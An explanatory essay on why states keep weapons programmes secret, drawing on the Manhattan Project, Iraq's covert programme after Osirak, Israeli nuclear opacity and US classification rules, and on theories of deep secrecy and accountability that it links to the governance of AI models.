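# Secrecy in state weapons programmes: monopoly, accountability and the lessons for governing dangerous technology

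## What is kept secret in a weapons programme, and from whom

A secret weapons programme is a state effort to develop a weapon while withholding something important about it: that the programme exists, what it is for, how the weapon works, how well it works, or when the state would use it. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Soviet Union, Britain, Israel, South Africa and Iraq later ran their own secret nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union also ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed, and the United States flew stealth aircraft for years before admitting it had them.

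Governments have mostly justified secrecy in weapons programmes as protection against an enemy. Critics suspect that it serves at least as much to preserve a lead over rivals or to spare officials awkward questions. The argument has returned because AI companies and governments now withhold models, test results and rules, partly for the same reasons. But it is hard to debate while "secret" covers so many different situations.

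### Five things to hide and five audiences

The historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, treats secrecy as an organised activity that results in "some people knowing things, and other people not" (quoted in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). This description leaves open which things are kept secret and from whom.

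A state can hide the existence of a programme. The Pentagon hid Timberwind, a project for a nuclear-powered rocket, until the *New York Times* revealed it on the front page in April 1991. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government soon declassified the programme and then ended it. A state can also admit that an organisation exists but lie about its purpose. The Soviet Union presented Biopreparat, a network of biological weapons institutes, as a civilian pharmaceutical agency.

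The design of a weapon can stay secret long after everyone knows the weapon exists. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, yet in 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article with drawings of how one works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had little training in physics and no security clearance. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) recounts that he worked from interviews and encyclopaedia articles. The government eventually dropped the case.

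A weapon's performance is another category of secret, which includes its explosive yield, range, reliability and weak points. Wilson notes that the United States never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list, with yields, only in the 1990s. Programmes also keep secret a weapon's intended use, meaning its targets, the circumstances in which it would be used and who may give the order. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), a military command can learn what a secret capability does through a step called "inclusion", which gives it no authority to plan with the capability or deploy it.

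Governments sometimes give up one of these secrets to protect another. Within days of the Hiroshima bombing the United States published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Readers learned a good deal about the administrative decisions and the basic physics. According to Wellerstein, as cited by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, attention to these two subjects helped protect the technical secrets that lay between them, in the work of chemists, metallurgists and engineers.

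A weapons programme may keep secrets from five groups: enemies, allies, the legislature, the public and its own staff. Britain, an ally, sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, but a 1946 US law then cut it off from American nuclear information. Thousands of the project's workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium without knowing what it was for.

A secret kept from one group may be known to another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept it secret from most of Congress, which was paying for it, while spies inside the project were reporting to Stalin's government. When officials say they are keeping information from an enemy, it is therefore worth asking who else lacks it and whether the enemy already has it.

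Outsiders also differ in what they want to know, and those who call for more openness about nuclear weapons are rarely asking for bomb designs. During O'Leary's releases, according to Secrecy News, environmentalists wanted environmental records, arms controllers wanted figures on the stockpile and laser scientists wanted fusion research. There was plenty of classified technical data that nobody wanted, or that everyone agreed the government should withhold.

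### The American vocabulary

Most of the standard terms are American, because the United States publishes a good part of its rules for keeping secrets.

Classification levels grade information by the harm its release could do. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment.

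Compartmentalisation means dividing knowledge inside a programme so that each person learns only what their job requires. Even someone with a high clearance can see a document only if they also have a "need to know" what is in it. Groves enforced compartmentalisation strictly in the Manhattan Project.

A special access programme is a classified programme with stricter access limits than its classification level alone would require. The Department of Defense admits only the minimum number of people necessary, each of whom must contribute to running or overseeing the programme, and divides the material into "umbrellas", compartments and sub-compartments. The stated purpose is to help the armed forces "gain and maintain enduring military advantages".

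A black budget is public money spent on purposes hidden from the public and from most or all legislators. The research tables in the *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) of the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, list $58.7 billion on a single line called "Classified Programs". Other money appears in the budget of a department that does not spend it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* reports that $52.3 billion of the 2027 Air Force department budget goes straight to other agencies, some of it to secret intelligence programmes.

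Restricted Data, a legal category that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists. Ordinary classification requires an official's decision and applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. But the government has used its nuclear secrecy powers to classify work that private citizens did on their own, and Secrecy News reports that it did so most recently in 2001.

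### Deep and shallow secrets

None of these labels shows whether outsiders know that a secret exists. The law review article *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) offers the most useful distinction for this, extending to the state an idea that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had applied to private contracts. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what. It is deep if a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, so that nobody else can learn about it, check it or influence what the group does with it.

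The budget for American military intelligence is a shallow secret. The Pentagon has published only the total each year since 2012. The Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* reported that the figure had risen by nearly $16.4 billion in one year. Its readers could not learn what the money was for, but they knew enough to complain.

Some secrets are deeper than others, and Pozen proposes four measures of depth: how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they know it. The sort of people can matter more than the number. In Pozen's hypothetical example, intelligence officers know of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers barely increases the number who know, but the lawyers' main duty is to enforce the law, so they may well try to stop the plot. Timing matters because nobody can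 change a decision they learn about after the event.

Special access programmes can be ranked on this scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the government may admit to an "acknowledged" programme, while the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is classified. Both are still reported to the congressional defence committees. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, only the chairman and ranking minority member of each committee, eight people in all, may be told of a "waived" programme. Even a waived programme is therefore some way from the deepest kind of secret, because people from another branch of government, normally from both parties, know it exists.

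Pozen says that whether the atomic bomb was a deep secret depends on how one describes what was hidden. Everyone assumed that a country at war was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside the relevant science could have guessed that one of them was nuclear. The narrower description seems better for judging oversight, because a legislator who knew only that the army was working on new weapons had no reason to ask about uranium.

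Depth matters so much to overseers because they can investigate a shallow secret. A journalist can pursue it, and a committee can demand a briefing. When nobody outside suspects anything, their ability to contribute or object is, in Pozen's words, "not simply inhibited but nullified". The American freedom of information law has the same weakness. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that it is difficult to request records that one does not know exist. The people inside also miss out on information, because outsiders who might have spotted a flaw in the plan never come forward.

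Pozen does not claim that deep secrecy is always wrong. Some plans would fail if their targets had even a vague warning, and an announcement is very hard to take back. But this defence lets the people keeping the secret judge what counts as a good outcome. Making a secret shallow does not guarantee good conduct either. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal acts. The public may know that the government is withholding a file and still have no way to get it.

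### Accountability as a chain

Knowing about a weapons programme is not enough to control it. Accountability is the duty of decision-makers to explain and justify their conduct to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an "actor", such as an official or an agency, and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences ranging from criminal penalties to a ruined reputation. The possibility of consequences, even if none are imposed, distinguishes accountability from merely supplying information.

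Secrecy can break this chain at the first link, information, if the forum never learns that there is anything to ask about. It can also break the chain at judgement, because a committee chairman who hears about a waived programme cannot discuss it with the rest of the committee, or with an independent engineer who might know whether the technology will work.

Secrecy also weakens the last link, consequence, though this is easier to overlook. Bovens observes that many auditors and ombudsmen have no power to punish anyone, so they expose a problem and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. An auditor who is not allowed to tell parliament what he has found loses most of his influence, however good his access.

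The White House order on classification bans using it to hide lawbreaking. People with authorised access who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, with protection from retribution and a right of appeal. These are real safeguards, but only people who already have access to the secret can use them, and in a small programme they may all work for the same office.

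Publishing everything would not complete the chain either. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since publication does not oblige any particular body to examine the material. The American disclosures of the 1990s partly support his view. They confirmed widespread harm to health and the environment, and revealed that researchers in the 1940s had conducted radiation experiments on patients without informed consent. Yet Wilson concludes that such reforms did little to disrupt the nuclear weapons system, and officials soon reversed much of the openness.

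Most of the historical evidence about this kind of secrecy comes from the programmes in the table. They are a biased sample, because researchers can study a deep secret only after it has become known.

| Programme | Period of secret work | How it came into the open |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | 1942–1945 | President Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1943–1949 | Truman announced in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested one |
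| British atomic bomb | 1947–1952 | Ministers told Parliament in May 1948; first test in October 1952 |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | From the late 1950s | Israel still neither confirms nor denies having them |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1970s–1990 | President de Klerk disclosed them in March 1993 |
| Iraqi nuclear and biological weapons | 1970s–1991 | UN inspectors uncovered the programmes from 1991 onwards |
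| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat period) | 1970s–1992 | President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 |
| US stealth aircraft | 1970s–1988 | The Pentagon confirmed the research in 1980 and the F-117 in November 1988 |

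## Why governments hide weapons programmes

Officials who defend secrecy in a weapons programme usually cite national security, but the phrase covers several motives. A government may want to prevent an attack on an unfinished weapon, stop an enemy from finding a countermeasure, or keep its lead. It may fear that a rival will build the same weapon in response, or that other states will enforce a treaty or impose sanctions. It may want to avoid an argument at home, or its officials may classify information out of habit. These motives require hiding different facts from different people, and most of them eventually lapse. If secrecy continues after the stated reason for it has lapsed, officials may have another motive.

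### Avoiding attack before the weapon is ready

A state building a powerful weapon gets no protection from it until it works, so the state has good reason to hide the programme, or at least the location of its factories, from any enemy that could bomb them. That reason ends once the state can retaliate with the finished weapon.

Enemies have attacked unfinished programmes several times. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs during the Second World War on a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. In September 1980 Iranian jets attacked Iraq's nuclear research centre, days after Iraq invaded Iran.

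Israel's air strike on Iraq in June 1981 shows how an attack can change what a state hides. The target was Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France and built openly. International inspectors had access to it, and France had pledged to shut it down if it detected weapons work there, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. The Israeli government did not trust these safeguards.

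Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid on Osirak triggered a new covert weapons programme, although advocates of preventive strikes often credit the raid with keeping Iraq from getting the bomb. Khadduri, an Iraqi scientist, told the BBC that he and his colleagues were "only dabbling" in calculations before the raid, Ynetnews reported. The order to build a bomb came soon after the attack. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, enriching uranium, because it no longer had a reactor that could make plutonium. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq began work in 1982 on a method that uses powerful magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones.

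This time Iraq hid the work. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, the programme was code-named Petrochemical Complex 3, and the ministry in charge bought military equipment under cover of dams and fertiliser plants. UN inspectors arrived in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Two of them, Davis and Kay, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion over a decade. They judged that one hidden factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

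It is hard to be sure how much of this the raid caused, because much of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists recalling events many years later, and nobody knows what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor. But Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike achieved much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If he is right, Israel destroyed a visible facility of limited military use, and Iraq replaced it with a large hidden programme.

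Secrecy can protect a weapons programme from attack, but suspicion of a secret programme can also provoke an attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a formal model in which a state could invest in a weapon that would quickly shift the balance of power, and its rival could start a preventive war to stop it. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace follows because the state knows it would be attacked before it finished the weapon, and so does not invest. If the rival cannot see the investment, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is too late to stop. The rival understands this temptation, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that any weapon is being built.

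Suppose, for illustration, that the rival would suffer a loss of 100 if the weapon were completed, and a loss of 30 from a war certain to prevent this. War then looks worthwhile to the rival whenever it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 0.3. If it puts the chance at 0.4, it will attack even a state that has built nothing.

Osirak fits this account only in part, because Israel could see the reactor but could not tell what Iraq meant to use it for. Perfect transparency in the model therefore requires much more than admitting inspectors, and few real states could provide it.

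### Protecting a capability from countermeasures

Some weapons are worth hiding even after they are finished. A clandestine capability is a military capability that loses much of its value once the adversary learns of it and can counter it. For example, a technique for jamming a particular radio system may stop working once the enemy has read about it, whereas a new tank will still work. The state hides how such a capability works, and often that it exists, mainly from the adversary's armed forces. This motive ends when the adversary finds out or the state no longer needs the capability.

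American efforts to track Soviet submarines show what a government can lose when a secret gets out. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), the United States was very good at following Soviet nuclear missile submarines in the 1960s. Its leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviet Union would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States took years to recover some of its lost advantage.

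A hidden capability, however, brings no political benefit in peacetime, because it cannot frighten an enemy or reassure an ally who does not know about it. Most earlier scholarship concluded that states still have little reason to reveal such capabilities, but *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) argues that a long peacetime rivalry can make revealing worthwhile. A state must weigh the political benefit of revealing against the military benefit of concealing, and its choice depends largely on whether it could get the same military effect in another way (the capability's uniqueness) and how well the adversary is likely to respond. States are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate its effect and when the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt.

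Suppose revealing a capability brings a 0.4 chance of a political gain worth 100, for an expected gain of 40. If the adversary then finds a countermeasure, the state loses 80 in wartime value. In the third row of the table, the state has a partial substitute, so it would lose only 40.

| Situation | Chance of a countermeasure | Value lost if countered | Expected loss | Net result of revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
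| Slow adversary | 0.3 | 80 | 24 | +16 |
| Quick adversary | 0.8 | 80 | 64 | −24 |
| Quick adversary, partial substitute | 0.8 | 40 | 32 | +8 |

With no substitute, the state's expected gain from revealing the capability equals its expected loss when the chance of a countermeasure is 0.5. These figures assume that the capability would stay secret unless the state revealed it. If the quick adversary already had a 0.4 chance of discovering and countering it, revealing it would add only another 0.4. The expected loss from revealing would fall from 64 to 32, making it the better choice. A government that overestimates how well it can keep secrets will therefore conceal too much.

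Two American decisions in the 1980s illustrate the argument. According to East German intelligence, CANOPY WING was an American programme for disrupting Soviet military command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and the United States kept the programme secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying. Green and Long suggest that the United States lost little by doing so, because the interception method was hardly unique and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

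The evidence for the theory is still fairly thin. *Conceal or Reveal?* tests it on a single extended case, Cold War anti-submarine warfare, and the accounts of CANOPY WING rest on one side's intelligence reports. The naval strategist Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a state can also reveal only part of a weapon's secrets, showing what it does but withholding the technical details. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly in war, because its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

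The United States seems to have managed partial disclosure with stealth aircraft. It let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked but, according to an architect of the deception, fed it misleading details. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. This does not prove the deception worked, since the Soviet Union might have struggled even with accurate information.

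### Keeping a lead and avoiding a rival's response

States use secrecy to prevent imitation as well as countermeasures. A state that wants to keep its lead hides designs, materials and production methods from any country that might copy them, including its allies. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange about when states should reveal capabilities. Secrecy also preserves surprise if a government intends to use the weapon, as American leaders did with the atomic bomb. Once a rival has worked out or stolen a particular secret, hiding it no longer helps the state keep its lead over that rival.

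Secrecy can also slow research in the country that imposes it. A US government commission warned in 1957 that classifying too much holds back science and so reduces the lead time that comes from a free exchange of ideas. Forty years later, Moynihan quoted the warning in his *Chairman's Foreword* to the report of another commission on secrecy. He accepted that governments can hide scientific discoveries for a while, especially in weapons work, but thought that someone else usually has the same idea before long.

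A state may also fear that news of its programme will provoke a rival into starting or enlarging one of its own. It then needs to hide the programme's existence or scale rather than its technical details. Mahnken (2021) writes in *Selective Disclosure* that China's armed forces concealed new weapons for years under a strategy of "hide and bide", to delay a concerted response. China later began to show its weapons off, and in 2015 it paraded two new types of missile in public for the first time. A state loses this reason for secrecy when rivals have started to respond anyway, or when it would rather impress them.

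Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as opacity. American intelligence concluded in 1961 that Israel would probably have a weapon by 1966 or 1967, and by 1969 the US government had decided that it had one. That September, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and that the United States would probably not press it to give up the programme.

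American officials wanted Israel to stay quiet about its nuclear weapons because they worried that Egypt and Syria would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection, and that the Arab states might eventually build weapons themselves. They also worried about countries further away, such as India and Japan. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials didn't expect to keep the secret completely, and the *New York Times* printed a leak about the arsenal in 1970. The administration hoped that enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years.

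This was part of a wider pattern. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that a state that supports a rule will sometimes conceal other states' violations of it. They studied how the United States treated secret nuclear programmes after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all members but five promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that a government that discovers a violation considers whether publicity would make the violator stop and whether it would lead other states to arm. Those states might arm because they feel threatened, or because they conclude that breaking the rule is common and has few consequences. If publicity would not stop the violator and would probably lead others to arm, the government has reason to say nothing.

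Of the 13 cases examined, the United States concealed what it knew about another country's programme in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. It shared its information in the other eight. American officials disclosed Brazil's programme, for instance, because they saw little risk that other countries would respond by building bombs, even though they did not expect Brazil to give way.

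The evidence on motive is strongest for Israel, because Kissinger and his colleagues set out this reasoning in writing. In other cases the United States had further reasons to overlook weapons programmes. During the 1980s it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and it regarded Iraq as a useful counterweight to Iran. Concealment also weakens the rule itself if states suspect that the main enforcer hides violations, because official silence then no longer reassures them that nobody is cheating.

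### Escaping treaties, sanctions and opposition at home

A state that has promised not to build a weapon must hide the programme, or at least its purpose, from inspectors and from governments that could impose sanctions. Iraq had joined the NPT before it began its covert work, and weak inspections made that work easier to hide. International inspectors visited the nuclear sites that governments chose to declare, and until 1991 they never carried out a special inspection of a suspicious site. The Soviet Union had also promised not to build biological weapons, so it had the same reason to hide its programme.

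Iraq kept hiding part of its nuclear weapons programme after most of it had come to light. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from uranium that was under international safeguards. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, this emerged only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, General Hussein Kamel, defected in August 1995, more than four years after the effort had ended. Iraq may have kept the secret during those years because it feared longer sanctions, since it no longer had an unfinished bomb to protect from attack.

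A state should no longer need secrecy to escape treaties and sanctions once it gives up the weapon or openly accepts the penalties, but South Africa shows that secrecy can last longer. Its government, already under sanctions over apartheid, secretly built six nuclear bombs. President F. W. de Klerk then ended the programme, and South Africa dismantled the bombs before it joined the NPT in July 1991. He did not tell Parliament until March 1993, more than a year and a half later. During that time there were no bombs for an enemy to attack or devise a countermeasure to. De Klerk's government may have feared damage to its credibility abroad, or an awkward argument at home during the negotiations to end white rule.

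Governments also hide a programme's cost, dangers or existence from legislators and voters to avoid opposition at home. They can have a respectable reason for this, since a government cannot tell a whole country something without also telling its enemies. But secrecy also spares them from having to defend the programme. In 1993 Senator John Kerry said that, of the thousands of classified documents he had seen about missing American servicemen, he thought at most a couple of hundred pages still deserved classification. More often than not, he said, officials had used classification "to hide negative political information, not secrets". Those documents were classified under the same system as weapons files. This motive for secrecy lasts as long as disclosure would embarrass somebody, which can be long after the weapon is obsolete.

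### Bureaucratic habit

Some secrecy serves no plan. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing around the end of the First World War, thought every bureaucracy tries to strengthen its position by hiding what it knows and intends. In a passage that Harper's translated in *Weber* (2009), he calls the "official secret" the bureaucracy's own invention. He accepted that some matters require secrecy for practical reasons, but thought officials defended it fanatically far beyond those matters. In his view, a poorly informed parliament suits officials because it is weak.

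Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, applied this idea to the United States. He chaired a commission on government secrecy that Congress set up after the Cold War and that reported in 1997. Moynihan describes secrecy as a form of regulation that limits what citizens may know. The government publishes ordinary regulations, which tell citizens how to behave, but it does not tell them what these limits are. In 1995 officials made 21,871 original Top Secret decisions and another 374,244 that repeated or built on earlier ones. Moynihan asked whether there could really be some 400,000 new secrets that would each do exceptionally grave damage if disclosed.

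Agencies also hide things from one another. Moynihan compares the government to a market in which each agency holds on to its secrets until it can get something in return. His main example is VENONA, an Army project that decoded the messages of Soviet spies from the 1940s onwards. The Soviet Union learned of it in 1948 from an American cipher clerk. The CIA did not hear of it until 1952, and President Truman may never have been told. The government kept the secret from the American public for decades after the Soviet Union had learned it. In an official account of VENONA, two historians nevertheless described continued secrecy as "not illogical" during the Korean War, when commanders were reluctant to give up any possible advantage in code-breaking.

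Unlike the other motives for secrecy, habit has no event that ends it. The diplomat and historian George Kennan wrote to Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan that much of the American secrecy system had grown out of efforts to penetrate Stalin's Soviet Union. Moynihan told the Senate that the system was still largely intact after that adversary had disappeared (*Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, 1997). According to Mahnken, one reason this happens in weapons programmes is that officials often conceal things by following classification guides and standard procedures, without weighing the case. When they do weigh it, they tend to give the risks of disclosure more weight than its hypothetical benefits.

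Weber's theory does not explain everything, however. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* notes that the executive branch itself began most of the American effort to reduce secrecy in the 1990s, and that Congress opposed much of it. Legislators gain power from information, so one might have expected them to support the effort, but some presumably thought the secrets were worth keeping.

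### What an enemy needs to know

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by threatening consequences it wants to avoid. Holmes cites Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will and belief, so if any of the three is zero, there is no deterrence. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine works, but it does not deter the American general who orders an attack, because the Soviet Union has not yet announced it.

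A state can often protect its technical lead by keeping a nuclear weapon's design secret and still deter adversaries, who can fear the weapon without knowing how to build it. Hiding an unfinished weapon does not weaken deterrence either, because the state has nothing yet to threaten with. Once the weapon works, a state that wants it to deter has to let its enemies know it exists.

The conflict is sharpest for capabilities that depend on surprise. A vague warning may not help, because the adversary can dismiss it as a bluff, while a convincing demonstration may show the adversary which weaknesses to fix. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described the Pentagon's compromise in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." But Mahnken (2020) warned that rivals who underestimate hidden American capabilities may become overconfident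 and start a war they would otherwise have avoided.

States that hide a weapon to avoid sanctions or a rival's response can still try to deter enemies without announcing it. Israel relies on its enemies' belief that its weapons exist. That belief did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking in October 1973, although they aimed mainly to recover territory that Israel had occupied in 1967. The bomb may have failed to deter them, or it may have discouraged them from attempting more. South Africa planned to say nothing at first, then tell the United States or another major power privately if the country came under serious threat, and go public only if that brought no help. The plan was never tested. It would have required a government in crisis to quickly convince others, who had good reason to suspect a bluff, that its bombs were real.

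Crises sometimes lead states to reveal hidden capabilities because they need an adversary to know about them. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three situations in which states may do this: when they want a substitute for military action, when they want to reduce the risks of a dangerous confrontation, and when they need to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

Hiding a weapon from a state's own legislature or public does not help deter an enemy, but it need not weaken deterrence either, provided that the enemy learns of the weapon some other way. Once the enemy knows the weapon exists, however, the government can no longer cite the enemy as its reason for hiding that fact from its own citizens.

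## Does secrecy mainly serve monopoly and later use?

Officials may adopt secrecy to protect a country from one enemy and keep it for other purposes after that enemy has gone. A stronger claim is that states hide weapons mainly to prevent anyone else from having them and to use them later by surprise. The Manhattan Project is the best case for testing this claim because it became clear before the American bomb was ready that Germany, the enemy that had prompted the project, had no bomb, and because historians can now read many of the papers in which American officials discussed what to do next.

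### How to test the claim

The claim combines two motives for secrecy that last for different lengths of time. A state that wants a monopoly must keep its designs and production methods secret for as long as it wants to stay ahead. A state that plans a surprise attack needs secrecy only until the attack, and one that only fears a rival's bomb can relax its secrecy once it learns the rival has none.

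Two dates help separate these motives. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the war ended within days.

| Main purpose of the secrecy | Expected change in late 1944 | Expected change after August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against a German bomb | It loosens | It ends, if it has not already |
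| Surprise attack on Japan | None | The bomb's existence comes out, and there is less reason to hide the rest |
| Lasting monopoly | None | Designs and production methods stay secret |

The test has weaknesses, because bureaucratic habit would also have kept secrets in place on both dates, and officials who already saw the Soviet Union as the next enemy could have regarded an American monopoly as a form of defence. If secrecy persisted, fear of Germany cannot be the whole explanation, but the test cannot show what else officials wanted. The best evidence for that is what they wrote at the time about targets, allies and the years after the war.

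### A defensive beginning

Scientists asked for secrecy about nuclear research in 1939, before any general did. Physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split, and that the neutrons it releases might split others in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. Refugee physicists in the United States urged their colleagues to stop publishing. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, most scientists ignored them until war broke out in Europe. From April 1940 a committee persuaded most researchers to hold back sensitive papers.

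The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard pressed hardest for secrecy. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that he stopped Enrico Fermi from publishing a result about graphite that would have helped anyone trying to build a reactor. He could not stop a French team from publishing evidence in April 1939 that a chain reaction was possible. Szilard and his allies were afraid of Hitler's scientists. They can't have been protecting an American monopoly, because the United States did not yet have a serious programme.

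Once officials took over, they had more than one motive for secrecy. In a 1995 article on the project's choice of targets, Arjun Makhijani quotes a memo of 9 March 1942 in which Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told him that using atomic bombs successfully "might be determining in the war effort". Makhijani notes that Bush also thought it would be exceedingly serious if the enemy succeeded first. Two days after the memo, Roosevelt authorised the work and asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, explains that officials came to read this phrase as an order to hide even the project's existence. So when American leaders imposed their strictest secrecy, they still feared a German bomb but were already thinking of winning the war with their own.

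### Japanese targets, May 1943

On 5 May 1943 five senior men, including Bush and General Groves, discussed where to drop the first bomb. Most favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others replied that the bomb should land in water too deep for easy salvage if it failed to explode. According to Groves's summary, the group chose Japan as the target because the Japanese "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it" as the Germans.

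This evidence does not fit the claim well. If plans for use had determined the secrecy, officials would have picked a target first and then hidden whatever the attack required. At this meeting, they instead picked a target that would help keep their knowledge from Germany. They feared a German bomb, so they wanted to avoid dropping their own where German scientists might recover it.

The men had not settled on a plan. Makhijani calls the discussion a "blue-sky exercise", since the Allies were more than a year away from landing in Normandy. In August 1943 the same committee warned that if the war dragged on, Germany might have a usable bomb first, and the United States might suffer atomic attacks before it could retaliate. But it also thought an American bomb might be ready between the autumn of 1944 and January 1945. Allied commanders expected heavy losses in Europe, yet Makhijani found no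 sign that anyone had planned to use the bomb there.

Later in 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, which the United States never intended to use in the European theatre. Two official historians, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, took this choice to mean that Japan was already the target. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because Groves kept the British Lancaster as a possible backup and the head of the American air forces insisted for his own reasons on an American aircraft.

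The scientists knew nothing about these discussions. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was "amazed" to learn of the 1943 meeting. Until Germany surrendered, he and his colleagues had believed it was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, remembered it the same way. Both men were recalling events from fifty years earlier, but their accounts agree and fit the strict compartmentalisation that Groves enforced.

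Many of these scientists had joined to beat Germany to the bomb, and secrecy kept them from learning that their leaders had begun to think about Japan. If they had known, some might have left, and the bomb might not have been ready in time. There is no evidence that Groves hid the discussion to prevent this, and he told almost nobody about targets in any case.

### Securing a lead before the war ended

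Some of the best evidence for a monopoly motive is how the United States treated its allies. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (June 1943) states that the project must be "even more drastically guarded" than other secret war work. Roosevelt's stated reason was the project's great importance to the nation, and he mentioned the enemy only in passing.

That August, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which set the terms for American and British cooperation. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with third parties. Britain also let the president decide what share it should have in the commercial uses of atomic energy after the war. The agreement did not require even the two partners to exchange information about design, construction and operation.

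Groves (1945) gives the terms in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, a briefing for Henry Stimson, the civilian head of the army. He also describes how the two governments were buying up uranium. In June 1944 they created a trust with $25 million to spend, and in September they reached an agreement with Belgium that provided for control of the rich ore deposits in the Belgian Congo for a further ten years. Groves gave the modest reason that the purchases would avoid using up North American ore, but he also referred openly to a policy of "gaining control of uranium ores throughout the world". By the end of the war, according to Ord, the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

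Defeating Germany and Japan did not require ten years of Congolese uranium. Buying ore is different from keeping secrets, but secrecy presumably helped secure the supply, since a rival that did not know why uranium mattered had little reason to compete for it.

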